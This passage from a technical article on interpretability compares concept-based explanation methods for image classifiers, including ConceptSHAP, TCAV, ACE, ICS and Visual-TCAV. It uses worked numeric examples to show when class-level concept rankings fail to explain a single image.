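One example in the paper shows why it can help to look at sets of concepts. Each of $n$ independent concepts is present in half of the images, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present. Anyone who knows all but one of the concepts still has to guess the output, so any set of $n-1$ concepts has completeness 0, while the full set has completeness 1. By symmetry, each concept's ConceptSHAP score is $1/n$.

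Yeh and colleagues warn that the TCAV score could miss such concepts, and this can be checked for two of them, $a$ and $b$. The function $a + b - 2ab$ gives the right output for all four combinations, and its slope along $a$ is $1 - 2b$. Images with output 1 contain exactly one of the two concepts, so the slope is +1 when that concept is $a$ and −1 when it is $b$. If both kinds of image are equally common, the TCAV score of $a$ is 0.5, which the significance test treats as meaningless. Yet adding or removing $a$ would reverse the output for every image, a dependence that appears in the per-image slopes but is lost in the class score.

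Completeness is an accuracy over a dataset, which means that an image enters it only as a right or a wrong answer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes the averaging explicit for the simplest case, with one concept $c(x)$ and a prediction $f(x)$ that can each be only +1 or −1. The accuracy term in the numerator of completeness then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = 1,-1} \big|\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot P(c(x) = \ell)$$

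Suppose half of all images show the word "police", and the classifier predicts "police van" for 90% of the images with the word and 30% of those without it. The averages inside the bars are 0.8 and −0.4, and the formula gives 0.8, which is also how often someone would match the classifier by answering "van" whenever the word appears and "not a van" otherwise. The calculation treats all images with the word the same, including those in which the classifier relied on something else.

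Completeness also poses a problem for explaining a classifier's mistakes. Yeh and colleagues define it by accuracy on the dataset's labels, so a concept that only helps to reproduce the classifier's errors does not raise it. This definition conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep correct labels out of tests of faithfulness.

The paper also defines a version of ConceptSHAP for each class, which uses only the images with that label. On a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, a concept with the texture of grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The researchers attribute this to the prairie in which these animals appear. Because the score describes the class as a whole, it would be of little help in explaining the prediction for a photograph of a rabbit on a kitchen floor.

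An experiment with film reviews in the same paper shows that a concept can contribute more to completeness than another yet change predictions less. One concept consisted of phrases that condemn a film outright, and another of milder complaints. Appending five phrases from the first concept to each test review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, where lower means more negative. Phrases from the second lowered it only to 0.364. ConceptSHAP nevertheless ranked the milder concept higher, with 0.306 against 0.280. The researchers suspect that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews, which the harsher one can't explain. That would be a good reason to rank it higher for the dataset, but the ranking would mislead a reader about which kind of phrase had the larger effect in a single review containing both.

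### How ACE's ranking was tested

Ghorbani and colleagues checked whether ACE's top-ranked concepts affect predictions, using two measures they adapted from work on single images. The *smallest sufficient concepts* are the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the classifier to predict the class. The *smallest destroying concepts* are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

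The researchers drew 1,000 ImageNet validation images at random from the 100 classes they had applied ACE to. They cut each image into segments and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then added or removed concepts from most to least important and recorded the classifier's accuracy. For comparison, they repeated this in random order and in reverse.

With only the top five concepts, the classifier came "within 80% of the original accuracy", which presumably means it kept four fifths of that accuracy. Removing the top five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right.

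In another experiment, the researchers made 100 images per class by pasting examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The classifier assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. For some classes, the most important concepts are enough for the classifier to recognize the class even when the parts of the object are scattered.

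These results are good evidence that ACE's rankings pick out regions that the classifier needs. But they are averages over images, and a single image can differ from them. Removing five concepts together doesn't show which one mattered, and if only one of the five appears in the photograph, the test removes only that one. Up to a fifth of the images kept their label without the top five, and the average doesn't show which images these were or what the classifier relied on in them. The test also can't confirm the order within the top five. Finally, deleting part of an image leaves a hole that can itself confuse a classifier, whatever that part showed.

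The two measures were originally meant for single images, so Ghorbani and colleagues could have reported a smallest destroying set for each photograph in the same experiment. They used the measures to evaluate explanations of classes, and an average is reasonable for that purpose.

### Four police vans

In the paper's own example of a police van, ACE found that the word "police" on the vehicle was important for the class and that the asphalt under it was not. An example with invented numbers for four photographs shows how such a ranking can pass a deletion test and still be wrong about one of the photographs.

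Suppose the logit for "police van" is 2 times the wheel coordinate, plus 3 times the lettering coordinate, plus 0.5 times the asphalt coordinate. The logit of the rival class is 4 in every photograph. The coordinates for wheel, lettering and asphalt are (1, 2, 1) in photograph A, (2, 0, 2) in B, (1, 2, 0) in C and (0, 2, 1) in D. The lettering coordinate is 0 in B, perhaps because the angle hides the word "police". The table gives each concept's contribution relative to a baseline coordinate of zero.

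| Photograph | Wheel | Lettering | Asphalt | Van logit | Logit without lettering | Logit without wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 5 |

The classifier labels all four photographs correctly. Lettering has the highest mean contribution at 4.5, followed by the wheel at 2 and asphalt at 0.5. This ranking is correct for the class. In B, however, lettering contributes nothing, the wheel contributes 4, and even asphalt, ranked last for the class, contributes more than lettering.

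A deletion test would not reveal the problem. Deleting lettering changes the label of A, C and D, so accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, while deleting the wheel changes only the label of B. From these averages alone, the ranking seems right to put lettering first. If the test deleted lettering and the wheel together, all four labels would change, and B would look like another success for the ranking.

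The other class scores don't help with B either. The last step is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and the sensitivities are 2, 3 and 0.5 in every photograph. All are positive, so all three TCAV scores are 1 and the concepts tie. The Sobol indices separate the concepts, with averages of about 0.70 for lettering, 0.29 for the wheel and 0.02 for asphalt. For B alone they are 0, 0.94 and 0.06, but a user who received only the averages would not know this.

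Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues pointed out this gap in *MACE* (2020), within a few years of TCAV. They wrote that existing methods did not estimate the relevance of concepts, which they considered critical for "explaining the individual class predictions". The phrase could refer to single classes rather than single images, but their formula gives a separate value for every image. MACE attaches an extra network to the classifier and trains it to imitate the classifier's probabilities. This network represents each concept in an image as a short vector, and a weighted sum of the vector's entries is the concept's relevance to the class. For one photograph of a wolf, the classifier's second choice was "fox", and only the legs had positive relevance for that class. These scores come from the extra network, so they describe the classifier only as accurately as that network imitates it.

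Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* that if a steering wheel is a key concept for "car", existing methods give it the same importance in every photograph of a car, even when no steering wheel is visible. Their method scores each concept for each image, then averages these scores to rank concepts for the class, so it can explain both single images and the class as a whole.

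### When a class score can serve for one image

In the police van example, one class-level number does carry over to B. It is the weight of each concept in the logit, not its mean contribution. The reason is easiest to see by writing out the last step of a network such as ResNet-50, which is linear:

$$g_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

The activation is the sum of the concept vectors times their coordinates, plus a residual $r$, so

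$$g_k(a) = b_k + \sum_i u_i\,(w_k \cdot v_i) + w_k \cdot r$$

The *class weight* of concept $i$ is $w_k \cdot v_i$. It depends on the classifier and the concept vector but not on the image. A concept's contribution to the logit, relative to a coordinate of zero, is its class weight times its coordinate in the image. For B, the contributions are 2 × 2 = 4 for the wheel, 3 × 0 = 0 for lettering and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for asphalt. Fel and colleagues show in *A Holistic Approach* that several methods for scoring concepts in one image, including removing one concept at a time, reduce to this product when the last step is linear.

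An analyst can recover a concept's weight by dividing its mean contribution by its mean coordinate. Lettering has a mean contribution of 4.5 and a mean coordinate of 1.5, so its weight is 3. This works only because the weight is the same in every image.

The rule holds for logits but not for probabilities, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities is nonlinear. If "police van" and its rival were the only classes, the van's lead of 4.5 in A would give it a probability of 0.99, and its lead of 1 in B a probability of 0.73. The same small increase in the wheel coordinate would raise the probability about 18 times as much in B as in A, although it would raise the logit equally in both.

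Like any contribution, the product depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the average of the four photographs instead of zero, lettering contributes 3 × (0 − 1.5) = −4.5 to B, because its absence makes B a less obvious police van than the others.

Two parts of the calculation are easy to leave out. The first is the term $w_k \cdot r$, which is the effect of everything the concepts fail to describe. If it is large, even an exact product accounts for only part of the logit. The second is the rival class's weights. The rival's logit is fixed in the example, but if the rival were "ambulance" and also gave wheels a weight of 2, wheels would contribute nothing to the gap between the classes in any photograph.

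### Where the class ranking fails

The simplest failure is that the top-ranked concept isn't in the image. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images of the class they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. If the classifier labels the other two "basketball", it must rely on something else. When the last step is linear, multiplying by the concept's coordinate in the image corrects this failure, provided the coordinate is zero when the concept is absent.

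A classifier can also predict the same class for different reasons. For "lemon", Fel and colleagues computed the importance of every concept in every image and found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. According to their scores, the classifier mislabelled an orange as "lemon" because of its peel, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape. A reader relying on the class ranking would attribute the roof error to peel too. Nobody checked independently that the roof's shape caused the error, but it is a more plausible cause than peel.

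To keep such differences visible, the same paper reports two figures for each concept. *Prevalence* is based on how many images have the concept as their most important one. *Reliability* is the classifier's accuracy on those images. In the lemon class, accuracy was only 40% on images whose most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects. For the four police vans, lettering would be most important in three photographs and the wheel in one, so a reader could see that the class contains an exception, which the mean contribution of 4.5 doesn't show. To find out which photograph is the exception, the user still has to go back to the per-image scores.

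The third failure, saturation, requires a nonlinear $g$. Suppose lettering levels off as stripes did in one of the zebra classifiers, so that its term in the logit is $6\min(u,1)$ instead of $3u$. Every number in the table stays the same, because the lettering coordinates are all either 0 or 2. The sensitivities, however, are now zero in A, C and D, where lettering contributes 6 to the logit, and positive only in B, which has no lettering. The TCAV score of lettering therefore falls from 1 to 0.25. Multiplying the slope by the coordinate doesn't fix this, since the product is zero in all four photographs.

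With a curved $g$, the effect of one concept can also depend on the others. Li and colleagues give the example of a guitar's strings, which identify the instrument only together with its body, because a violin has strings too. Strings then have no single class weight for a user to multiply, so the user has to work out their contribution for each image.

### What class rankings are good for

None of this makes class rankings wrong, because most of them were made to answer a different question. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to describe a whole class with a single measure. One model they applied it to grades eye disease in diabetics from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised them said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade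 1. That is a decision about the whole model, and the reasons for one patient's grade would have been a poor basis for it.

They also argue that explanations of single images can contradict each other within a class, which reduces users' trust. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a contradiction counts against a method only if the classifier treated the two images alike. In the police van example, the explanations of A and B correctly name different concepts as the most important.

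The case for averaging is stronger when the per-image measurements are noisy. Suppose the true sensitivity to a concept is positive in all 50 images of a class, but each measurement has a 20% chance of showing the wrong sign. The TCAV score would still be clearly above 0.5, at about 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.06 if the errors are independent. Averaging removes this kind of error, but it can't remove a mistake that affects every image in the same way, such as a concept vector that points partly towards another concept. It also treats real differences between images as if they were noise.

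A controlled experiment supports the use of TCAV for classes. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how reliable the captions were from network to network. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Accuracy on cabs stayed high in all four networks, but for cucumbers the networks sometimes relied on the caption. TCAV scores for the two classes followed this pattern closely.

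The researchers then showed 50 people saliency maps for single images from two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. People correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time (chance is 50%), and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This counts against using pixel maps of a few images to judge what a network does in general. It is weaker evidence against per-image concept scores, which would at least have included a separate score for the caption.

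In a user study in *CRAFT*, class-wide concepts were among the most useful explanations in two of three tasks, even without any explanation of the individual image.

A class ranking can also serve as a first guess about a photograph when nothing else is available. The guess that lettering mattered most is right for three of the four police vans. The exception is B, and checking its lettering coordinate, which is zero, would be enough to catch it.

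## Scoring a concept in one image with a concept vector

The simplest way to score a concept in one image is to report the sensitivity used to compute the TCAV score. This sensitivity differs from the concept's contribution, which the main alternatives measure by adding a baseline.

### From a slope to a contribution

Schrouff and colleagues don't take a large slope as proof of a large effect, and the formula for probabilities shows why. With two classes, the probability of one of them is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its lead in logits over the other, and the slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.09 at a probability of 0.1 and also at 0.9. If a concept raises the lead by 4.4, a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.9, but a probability of 0.9 rises only to 0.999, so the first effect is about eight times the second even though the starting slopes are equal.

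Their remedy is *Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity* (ICS), which averages the slope over a path from a baseline to the image. It adapts *integrated gradients*, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposed for input features such as pixels. Let $p_k(a)$ be the probability of class $k$ that the rest of the network computes from activation $a$, let $a'$ be the baseline activation, and let $v$ be the concept vector, with length one. Then

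$$\mathrm{ICS}_k(v) = \big[(a-a')\cdot v\big]\int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v \; d\alpha$$

The bracket is the displacement from the baseline to the image along the concept vector. The integral is the slope along that vector, averaged over the straight line between the two activations.

The zebra classifier whose response to stripes levels off shows the difference, now using the logit instead of the probability. The photograph lies 2 units from the unstriped baseline. The slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 1 and the score is 2 × 1 = 2. The stripes therefore added 2 to the logit, even though the slope at the photograph itself is 0.

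A positive ICS score means that the image's position along the vector $v$ raised the output relative to the baseline. It doesn't mean that the concept is present, because reversing $v$ flips the sign of both factors, so with a fixed baseline "red rather than green" and "green rather than red" get the same score.

### Choosing the baseline

Schrouff and colleagues tried several baselines meant to carry no information, including black, white and noisy images, and the *entropy-maximising* baseline, a nearby activation at which the network gives the classes roughly equal probability. They also proposed baselines that remove only the concept, such as the *concept-forgetting* baseline $a' = a - \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets how much of the concept to remove.

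With this baseline the integral disappears. The path from $a'$ to $a$ runs exactly along $v$, so the displacement is $\lambda$ and each point on the path is $a' + \alpha\lambda v$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_k(a'+\alpha\lambda v) = \lambda\,\nabla p_k(a'+\alpha\lambda v)\cdot v$$

The right-hand side, integrated from 0 to 1, is the ICS formula. The left-hand side integrates to the change in probability between the two ends, so

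$$\mathrm{ICS}_k(v) = p_k(a) - p_k(a')$$

ICS then reduces to the simplest form of contribution.

The result still depends on $\lambda$. If it is tiny, the activation barely changes and every concept looks irrelevant. If it is huge, the activation moves so far that every direction looks relevant. The *concept-occluding* baseline provides a principled choice of $\lambda$ by moving the activation just far enough to reach the boundary between concept examples and other images. Moving it twice as far reflects it across the boundary. Schrouff and colleagues found that an input that looked identical to the original could produce this reflected activation without changing the model's prediction, so removing a concept from an activation doesn't necessarily remove it from the scene.

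The entropy-maximising baseline also has a closed form, for the last layer of a two-class network:

$$\mathrm{ICS}(v) = \cos^2(v,w)\,\big(p(a) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of that layer. The researchers see this score as an improvement on the raw slope because it depends on the predicted probability and not on the length of $w$. But the cosine is the same for every image, and the probability is the same for every concept. The concepts therefore rank in the same order for every image, and no concept can count against a prediction above 0.5. In this special case, ICS has a value for each image but can't show that one image is an exception to the class.

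### Why the scores need not add up

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores of all the input features sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. ICS scores would also sum to this difference if the concept vectors were perpendicular and together spanned the whole activation space. But a handful of vectors can't span a space of 2,048 dimensions, and vectors for related concepts overlap, so the scores can miss part of this difference and count other parts twice.

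Even when concept vectors are perpendicular, ICS scores can't be reliably added together if each concept has its own concept-forgetting baseline. Suppose a network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 when it detects both stripes and a horse-like body, and 0.1 when either is missing. In an image with both, each concept scores 0.8, and the total of 1.6 is higher than any probability can be. If either stripes or a bristly mane is enough for the 0.9, both score 0 in an image that has both, because removing one leaves the probability unchanged. An ICS score is therefore best read alone, as a measure of one concept against one baseline.

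### Testing a score for one image

Schrouff and colleagues use a permutation test to rule out meaningless vectors. They train the concept vector 100 times on resampled examples, and for each resample they train ten more vectors with the labels "concept" and "not concept" shuffled. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled vectors classify new examples as well as the real ones do, they accept that the layer encodes the concept.

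To test one photograph, the analyst computes its ICS score with each of the same real and shuffled vectors. If the two sets of scores overlap, the photograph's score is no different from what a meaningless direction would give. An analyst who tests many concepts also has to correct for the number of tests. The procedure guards against chance results but does not detect a vector that mixes concepts, so a "beard" vector that partly encodes neckties would pass.

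### Results where the right answer is known

Schrouff and colleagues used BARS, a dataset of coloured bars with a known answer for every image. Their network recognises orientation, and switching a bar's colour changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average. Colour was nevertheless significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV scores do not depend on the size of the sensitivities.

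ICS gave colour a score near 0. Orientation scored about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones, as expected when the network gives "vertical" a probability of about 50% on the baseline and the bar moves it close to 100% or 0%. The choice of baseline matters even here, because the network gives a plain white image a 100% probability of "vertical". Relative to white, a vertical bar therefore produces almost no increase in probability for ICS to explain.

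The *Model Contrast Score* was used to compare the methods over many images. It is a concept's class-level score in a network that needs the concept, minus the concept's highest score for any class in a network that doesn't. The ideal for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, which is averaged over images, a larger Model Contrast Score is better. On BARS, TCAV's median was often 0 or 1, and for most concepts and layers the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, the medians for ICS were between 0.33 and 0.56.

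Colour is the harder test of the two concepts because the orientation network encodes it perfectly without using it. The colour network barely encodes orientation, so a significance test could have rejected its orientation vectors in advance.

A second dataset, BAM, consists of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. One network learns to classify the object and another the scene. For ResNet-50, the table shows the range of median contrast scores over three objects and three scenes.

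| Layer | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS, concept-forgetting | ICS, black image | ICS, entropy-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last block | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Last block | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Final layer | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

In the final layer, ICS separates relevant from irrelevant concepts with every baseline, while TCAV does not. But the size of an ICS score is hard to interpret by itself, since changing the baseline shrinks it by a factor of ten or more. The concept-forgetting results also use $\lambda = 100$, and a large $\lambda$ inflates scores. In earlier layers, ICS with the other two baselines is close to zero even for concepts the network relies on.

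Schrouff and colleagues suspect that these layers have too many dimensions for the number of example pictures. Many directions can then separate the examples, so each resample gives a different vector, and most of these vectors align poorly with the direction the network uses. When they cut the number of examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1 on BARS, the contrast score fell from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples helped in most layers of the BAM networks with the concept-forgetting baseline, but only marginally with a black baseline. An ICS score near zero in a wide layer can therefore mean either that the concept is irrelevant or that the vector is bad.

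### Results on photographs

The true relevance of each concept is unknown for ImageNet images. Schrouff and colleagues scored 100 zebra photographs in EfficientNet-B3, a more recent classifier, with a white baseline. The concepts "zebra", "striped" and "horse" scored high under both ICS and TCAV. TCAV gave "dotted" 0.18 and "zigzagged" almost 0, which suggests that these two concepts count against "zebra", but the ICS scores for both overlapped with those of shuffled vectors. The researchers take this as a hint that ICS is better at ignoring meaningless concepts. However, dots might slightly lower the zebra output, in which case TCAV would be right about the direction of the effect.

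In three zebra photographs, each taken from closer than the last, the ICS score for stripes rose and the score for "horse" fell. In basketball photographs, the scores rose and fell with how much of the jersey, floor or hoop was visible. The researchers picked these photographs by hand. A score that measured only a concept's presence in the image would show the same pattern, so these examples are consistent with ICS measuring the concept's contribution to the prediction but don't confirm it.

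For the basketball class as a whole, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey a score of 1 each, while ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. TCAV also gave perceived gender 0.85 and perceived race 0.91, but the ICS scores for both were indistinguishable from those of shuffled vectors. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model unbiased. The ICS score for race may be unreliable because the race vector classified examples with only 75% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game concepts, and poor vectors push ICS towards zero.

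### Adding a map of where the concept is

A single number doesn't show whether the network found the concept in the right part of the photograph. CAVLI, an early extension of TCAV, locates concepts by comparing regions of the image with the concept vector. The later *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds a map to the score. Its method has four steps.

1. Subtract the average activation of random images from the average activation of the concept's examples, and average the result over all positions. This leaves one weight per channel, where a channel is one of the numbers that the layer produces at each position.
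2. Weight the image's channels by these numbers and add them up at each position. Rescale the result so that 0 is typical of random images and 1 of the concept's examples. This is the concept map.
3. Apply integrated gradients to the class logit, from a baseline of all zeros, and keep only the positive scores. Rescale them so that their sum is the class's rise in logit over the baseline, divided by the largest such rise of any class.
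4. Multiply these scores by the map and by the positive channel weights (scaled to a maximum of 1), and add everything up.

In symbols, with positions $q$ and channels $i$,

$$\text{attribution} = \sum_q M_q \sum_i w_i\,G_{qi}$$

where $M$ is the map, $w$ the channel weights and $G$ the rescaled scores. The map is the same for every class and so shows presence; only the gradient scores depend on the class. For an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" received more than half of the normalised logit.

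Because the method discards negative scores, the attribution measures only evidence for a class, not against it. Attributions also can't be added across concepts, since those for "wheel" and "car" may include contributions from the same channels.

De Santis and colleagues tested the method much as Kim and colleagues had used captions to test TCAV. They trained five networks to recognise zebras, taxis and cucumbers, with a letter tag in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images, and tested them on wrongly tagged images. Accuracy would stay high if a network relied on the object and collapse if it relied on the tag. The method's attributions followed accuracy closely, but TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags, whichever mattered more.

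These are averages over 200 images per class, so they support the method for classes more than for any one image. One network, trained only on tagged images, classified anything without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag a score near zero, but it couldn't capture the real reason for the prediction, the absence of the other two tags, because it keeps only positive evidence from concepts it can locate.

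### Concepts from text instead of examples

All these scores need example pictures. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) uses words instead. It attaches a branch to the classifier and trains the branch to reproduce the output of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space. The branch can then score any phrase, such as "blue feather", for a given photograph. The gradients of this score show which channels support the phrase, and a weighted sum of those channels gives a map for the phrase.

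To measure contribution, CE-FAM takes up to about 20 of the channels most important to the phrase. It replaces them one by one with the layer's average value and plots the fall in the class probability. The contribution is the area under this curve, which is negative if the probability rises. The score is therefore based on measured changes in the output rather than on its slope. But a channel usually responds to several things, so replacing it may remove more than the named concept.

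In one case, a ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions of the photograph, the classifier labelled the bird correctly. This is good evidence about one image, because the check did not use the channels that produced the score. They acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of the contributions, but they did test the maps against hand-drawn masks. With the layer chosen automatically, the method located the concept correctly, by their criterion, in about 15% of cases for ResNet-50. That rate is low, though higher than those of the two rival methods.

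### Rankings by gradient size

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) still uses plain gradients. Its classifier represents each image as a graph, with one node per NMF concept. To rank the nodes, the paper takes the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each node's features and sums the absolute values. It describes the result as how much each concept contributes.

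The score measures sensitivity without a sign, so it can't separate concepts that raise the probability from those that lower it, and it misses concepts whose effect has levelled off. A concept missing from the image can also rank high, because the gradient depends on what would happen if the concept's features changed. Hossain and colleagues showed that deleting nodes in ranked order lowers the prediction faster than deleting them in random order on all four of their datasets, so the ranking carries some information about what the classifier uses. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the gradient still doesn't measure a concept's share of the prediction.

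Scoring a concept can be simpler when the classifier is built on concepts. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) converts an existing network into one whose last layer takes only named concepts as input. A concept's contribution to a class is then its weight for that class times its strength in the image relative to the training average. This product is exact for the converted network, but not for the original.

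### One vector per concept, or one per image

ICS and Visual-TCAV rely on the assumption that one vector can represent a concept in every photograph. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) challenge this assumption in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*. They fit a separate vector to each image instead of training one vector on many images. A person or a dataset supplies a mask that marks the concept, such as a car, and the method finds the weights for which the weighted sum of the channels best reproduces the mask.

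A single vector is not enough to represent "car" in several networks, where the fitted vectors split into separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars, and some vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training on as few as 50 to 100 images is enough to average out the smaller clusters.

This is a serious problem for a per-image score, because a vector trained mostly on close-up cars may point well away from the direction that encodes a distant car. ICS would then give "car" a low score in a street scene even if the network relied on the car. The permutation test wouldn't detect this error, because the vector does encode cars in general.

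A vector fitted to the photograph itself has drawbacks as a replacement. It requires a mask, and it depends on the background, because the features that separate a cat from a sofa differ from those that separate it from a dog. It also describes how the network represents the concept without showing whether the concept affects the output. An analyst could put such a vector into the ICS formula, but the scores for two photographs would then be based on different directions. The cluster averages are a compromise because they provide separate vectors for "near car" and "distant car" that still apply across images.

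### Using an ACE cluster as the examples

Vector-based scores don't require a person to collect the examples. ACE already turns each cluster into a concept vector to compute TCAV scores, and ICS can use the same vector. The analyst runs the cluster's segments and a set of random segments through the chosen layer, trains the vector, checks it with the permutation test, and computes the score for the photograph relative to a stated baseline. The random segments should have the same grey padding as the cluster's segments, or the vector may detect grey.

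In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues crop their own patches from regions to which the network responds strongly, find concepts with NMF, and take the 50 patches with the highest coordinate for each concept as its examples. They then score the concepts in single images with Visual-TCAV. Discovered and hand-picked concepts are directly comparable because they get their vectors in the same way. For a photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 labelled "traffic light", they scored concepts from the predicted class rather than the correct one.

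The method is weaker when clusters are small. ACE keeps 40 segments per cluster and compares them with 40 random ones. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, that gives about 0.04 examples per dimension, less than the 0.1 at which ICS lost two thirds of its contrast on BARS. Keeping more segments or adding altered copies would help. A cluster that mixes two things is harder to fix, because its vector points between them and the score doesn't measure either one.

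## Dividing one prediction among the discovered concepts

An ICS score measures one concept against one baseline, and the scores of several concepts need not add up to a meaningful total. Finding how much of a zebra logit came from stripes and how much from grass requires dividing a known total among the concepts. Concept discovery offers a way to do this, because methods such as NMF already represent an activation as a sum of concepts.

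### Attribution in concept coordinates

Fel and colleagues give the general recipe in *A Holistic Approach*. Take a photograph with activation $a$, find its concept coordinates $u$, and pass the rebuilt activation $uV^{\mathsf T}$ through the rest of the network. For class $k$ this gives a function of the coordinates alone:

$$F(u) = g_k(uV^{\mathsf T})$$

There may be only 10 or 25 of these coordinates. Any method that attributes an output to pixels can attribute it to concepts instead, by treating the coordinates as the input. Fel and colleagues adapted seven such methods. Three of them are natural candidates for dividing a logit, as are Shapley values, which their paper doesn't cover.

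- *Gradient times input* multiplies the slope of $F$ with respect to $u_i$ by $u_i$.
- *Integrated gradients* works as in ICS, with the slope averaged along a path from a baseline.
- *Occlusion* sets $u_i$ to zero and records how far $F$ falls.
- The *Shapley value* is the average rise in $F$ when concept $i$ joins the others, as in ConceptSHAP but for the logit of one image.

Suppose the last step of the network is linear. Then

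$$F(u) = b_k + \sum_i u_i c_i, \qquad c_i = w_k \cdot v_i$$

where $c_i$ is the class weight of concept $i$. With a baseline of zero, all four methods give the same answer, $u_i c_i$. The slope with respect to $u_i$ is $c_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input is $u_i c_i$, and integrated gradients only averages a constant. Setting $u_i$ to zero removes the term $u_i c_i$ and nothing else. The Shapley value averages that same change over all orders, and since the terms don't interact, the order makes no difference. (The paper's appendix gives integrated gradients an extra factor of one half. This looks like a slip, and it wouldn't change any ranking.)

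Some of the other methods fail here. SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the coordinates and returns $c_i$ for every image, so different images of a police van get the same concept scores. VarGrad takes the variance of those slopes, which is zero for every concept. RISE keeps one concept in full while scaling the others at random, and returns half of $u_i c_i$ plus a constant, so it ranks the concepts correctly but gets their amounts wrong.

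Fel and colleagues also prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal at the last layer under their deletion and insertion metrics. The choice among the first three therefore matters little at that layer, and much less than the choice of concept dictionary, baseline and output.

### Why the methods part company at earlier layers

If the network is cut earlier, $g$ is nonlinear and concepts can interact. In an invented example, a zebra photograph has coordinates of 2 for stripes ($s$) and 1 for a bristly mane ($m$). The table shows how each method divides a logit of 6 between the two concepts for three choices of $g$, with the share for stripes first in each pair.

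| Method | Additive: $2s + 2m$ | Both needed: $3sm$ | Either is enough: $6\min(s+m,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 4 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Shapley value | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Gradient times input and occlusion count the whole logit twice in the second column and assign none of it to any concept in the third, much as ICS does when each concept has its own baseline. The scores therefore can't be read as shares of the logit.

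Integrated gradients and Shapley values always sum to $F(u) - F(0)$, but they divide that total differently in the last column. Integrated gradients raises all the coordinates together in proportion, so stripes, with twice the coordinate, gets twice the credit. The Shapley value adds the concepts in full, one at a time. Whichever comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the possible orders gives them equal shares. Both methods describe the same function correctly, so no experiment on the network could show that one division is the true one. They follow different conventions for dividing a joint effect, and a reader needs to know which one the analyst used.

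The methods also need different amounts of computation. Fel and colleagues compute integrated gradients from 30 points on the path. An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset of the concepts, which means 1,024 runs for 10 concepts and more than 33 million for 25.

The zero baseline is also harder to justify at earlier layers. At the last layer, $F(0)$ is just the bias $b_k$. At earlier layers, it is the output of the remaining layers for an all-zero activation, which is unlike anything a photograph produces. Fel and colleagues found in experiments on a ResNet-50 that importance scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network. They chose NMF at the last layer with integrated gradients.

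### What the concepts leave out

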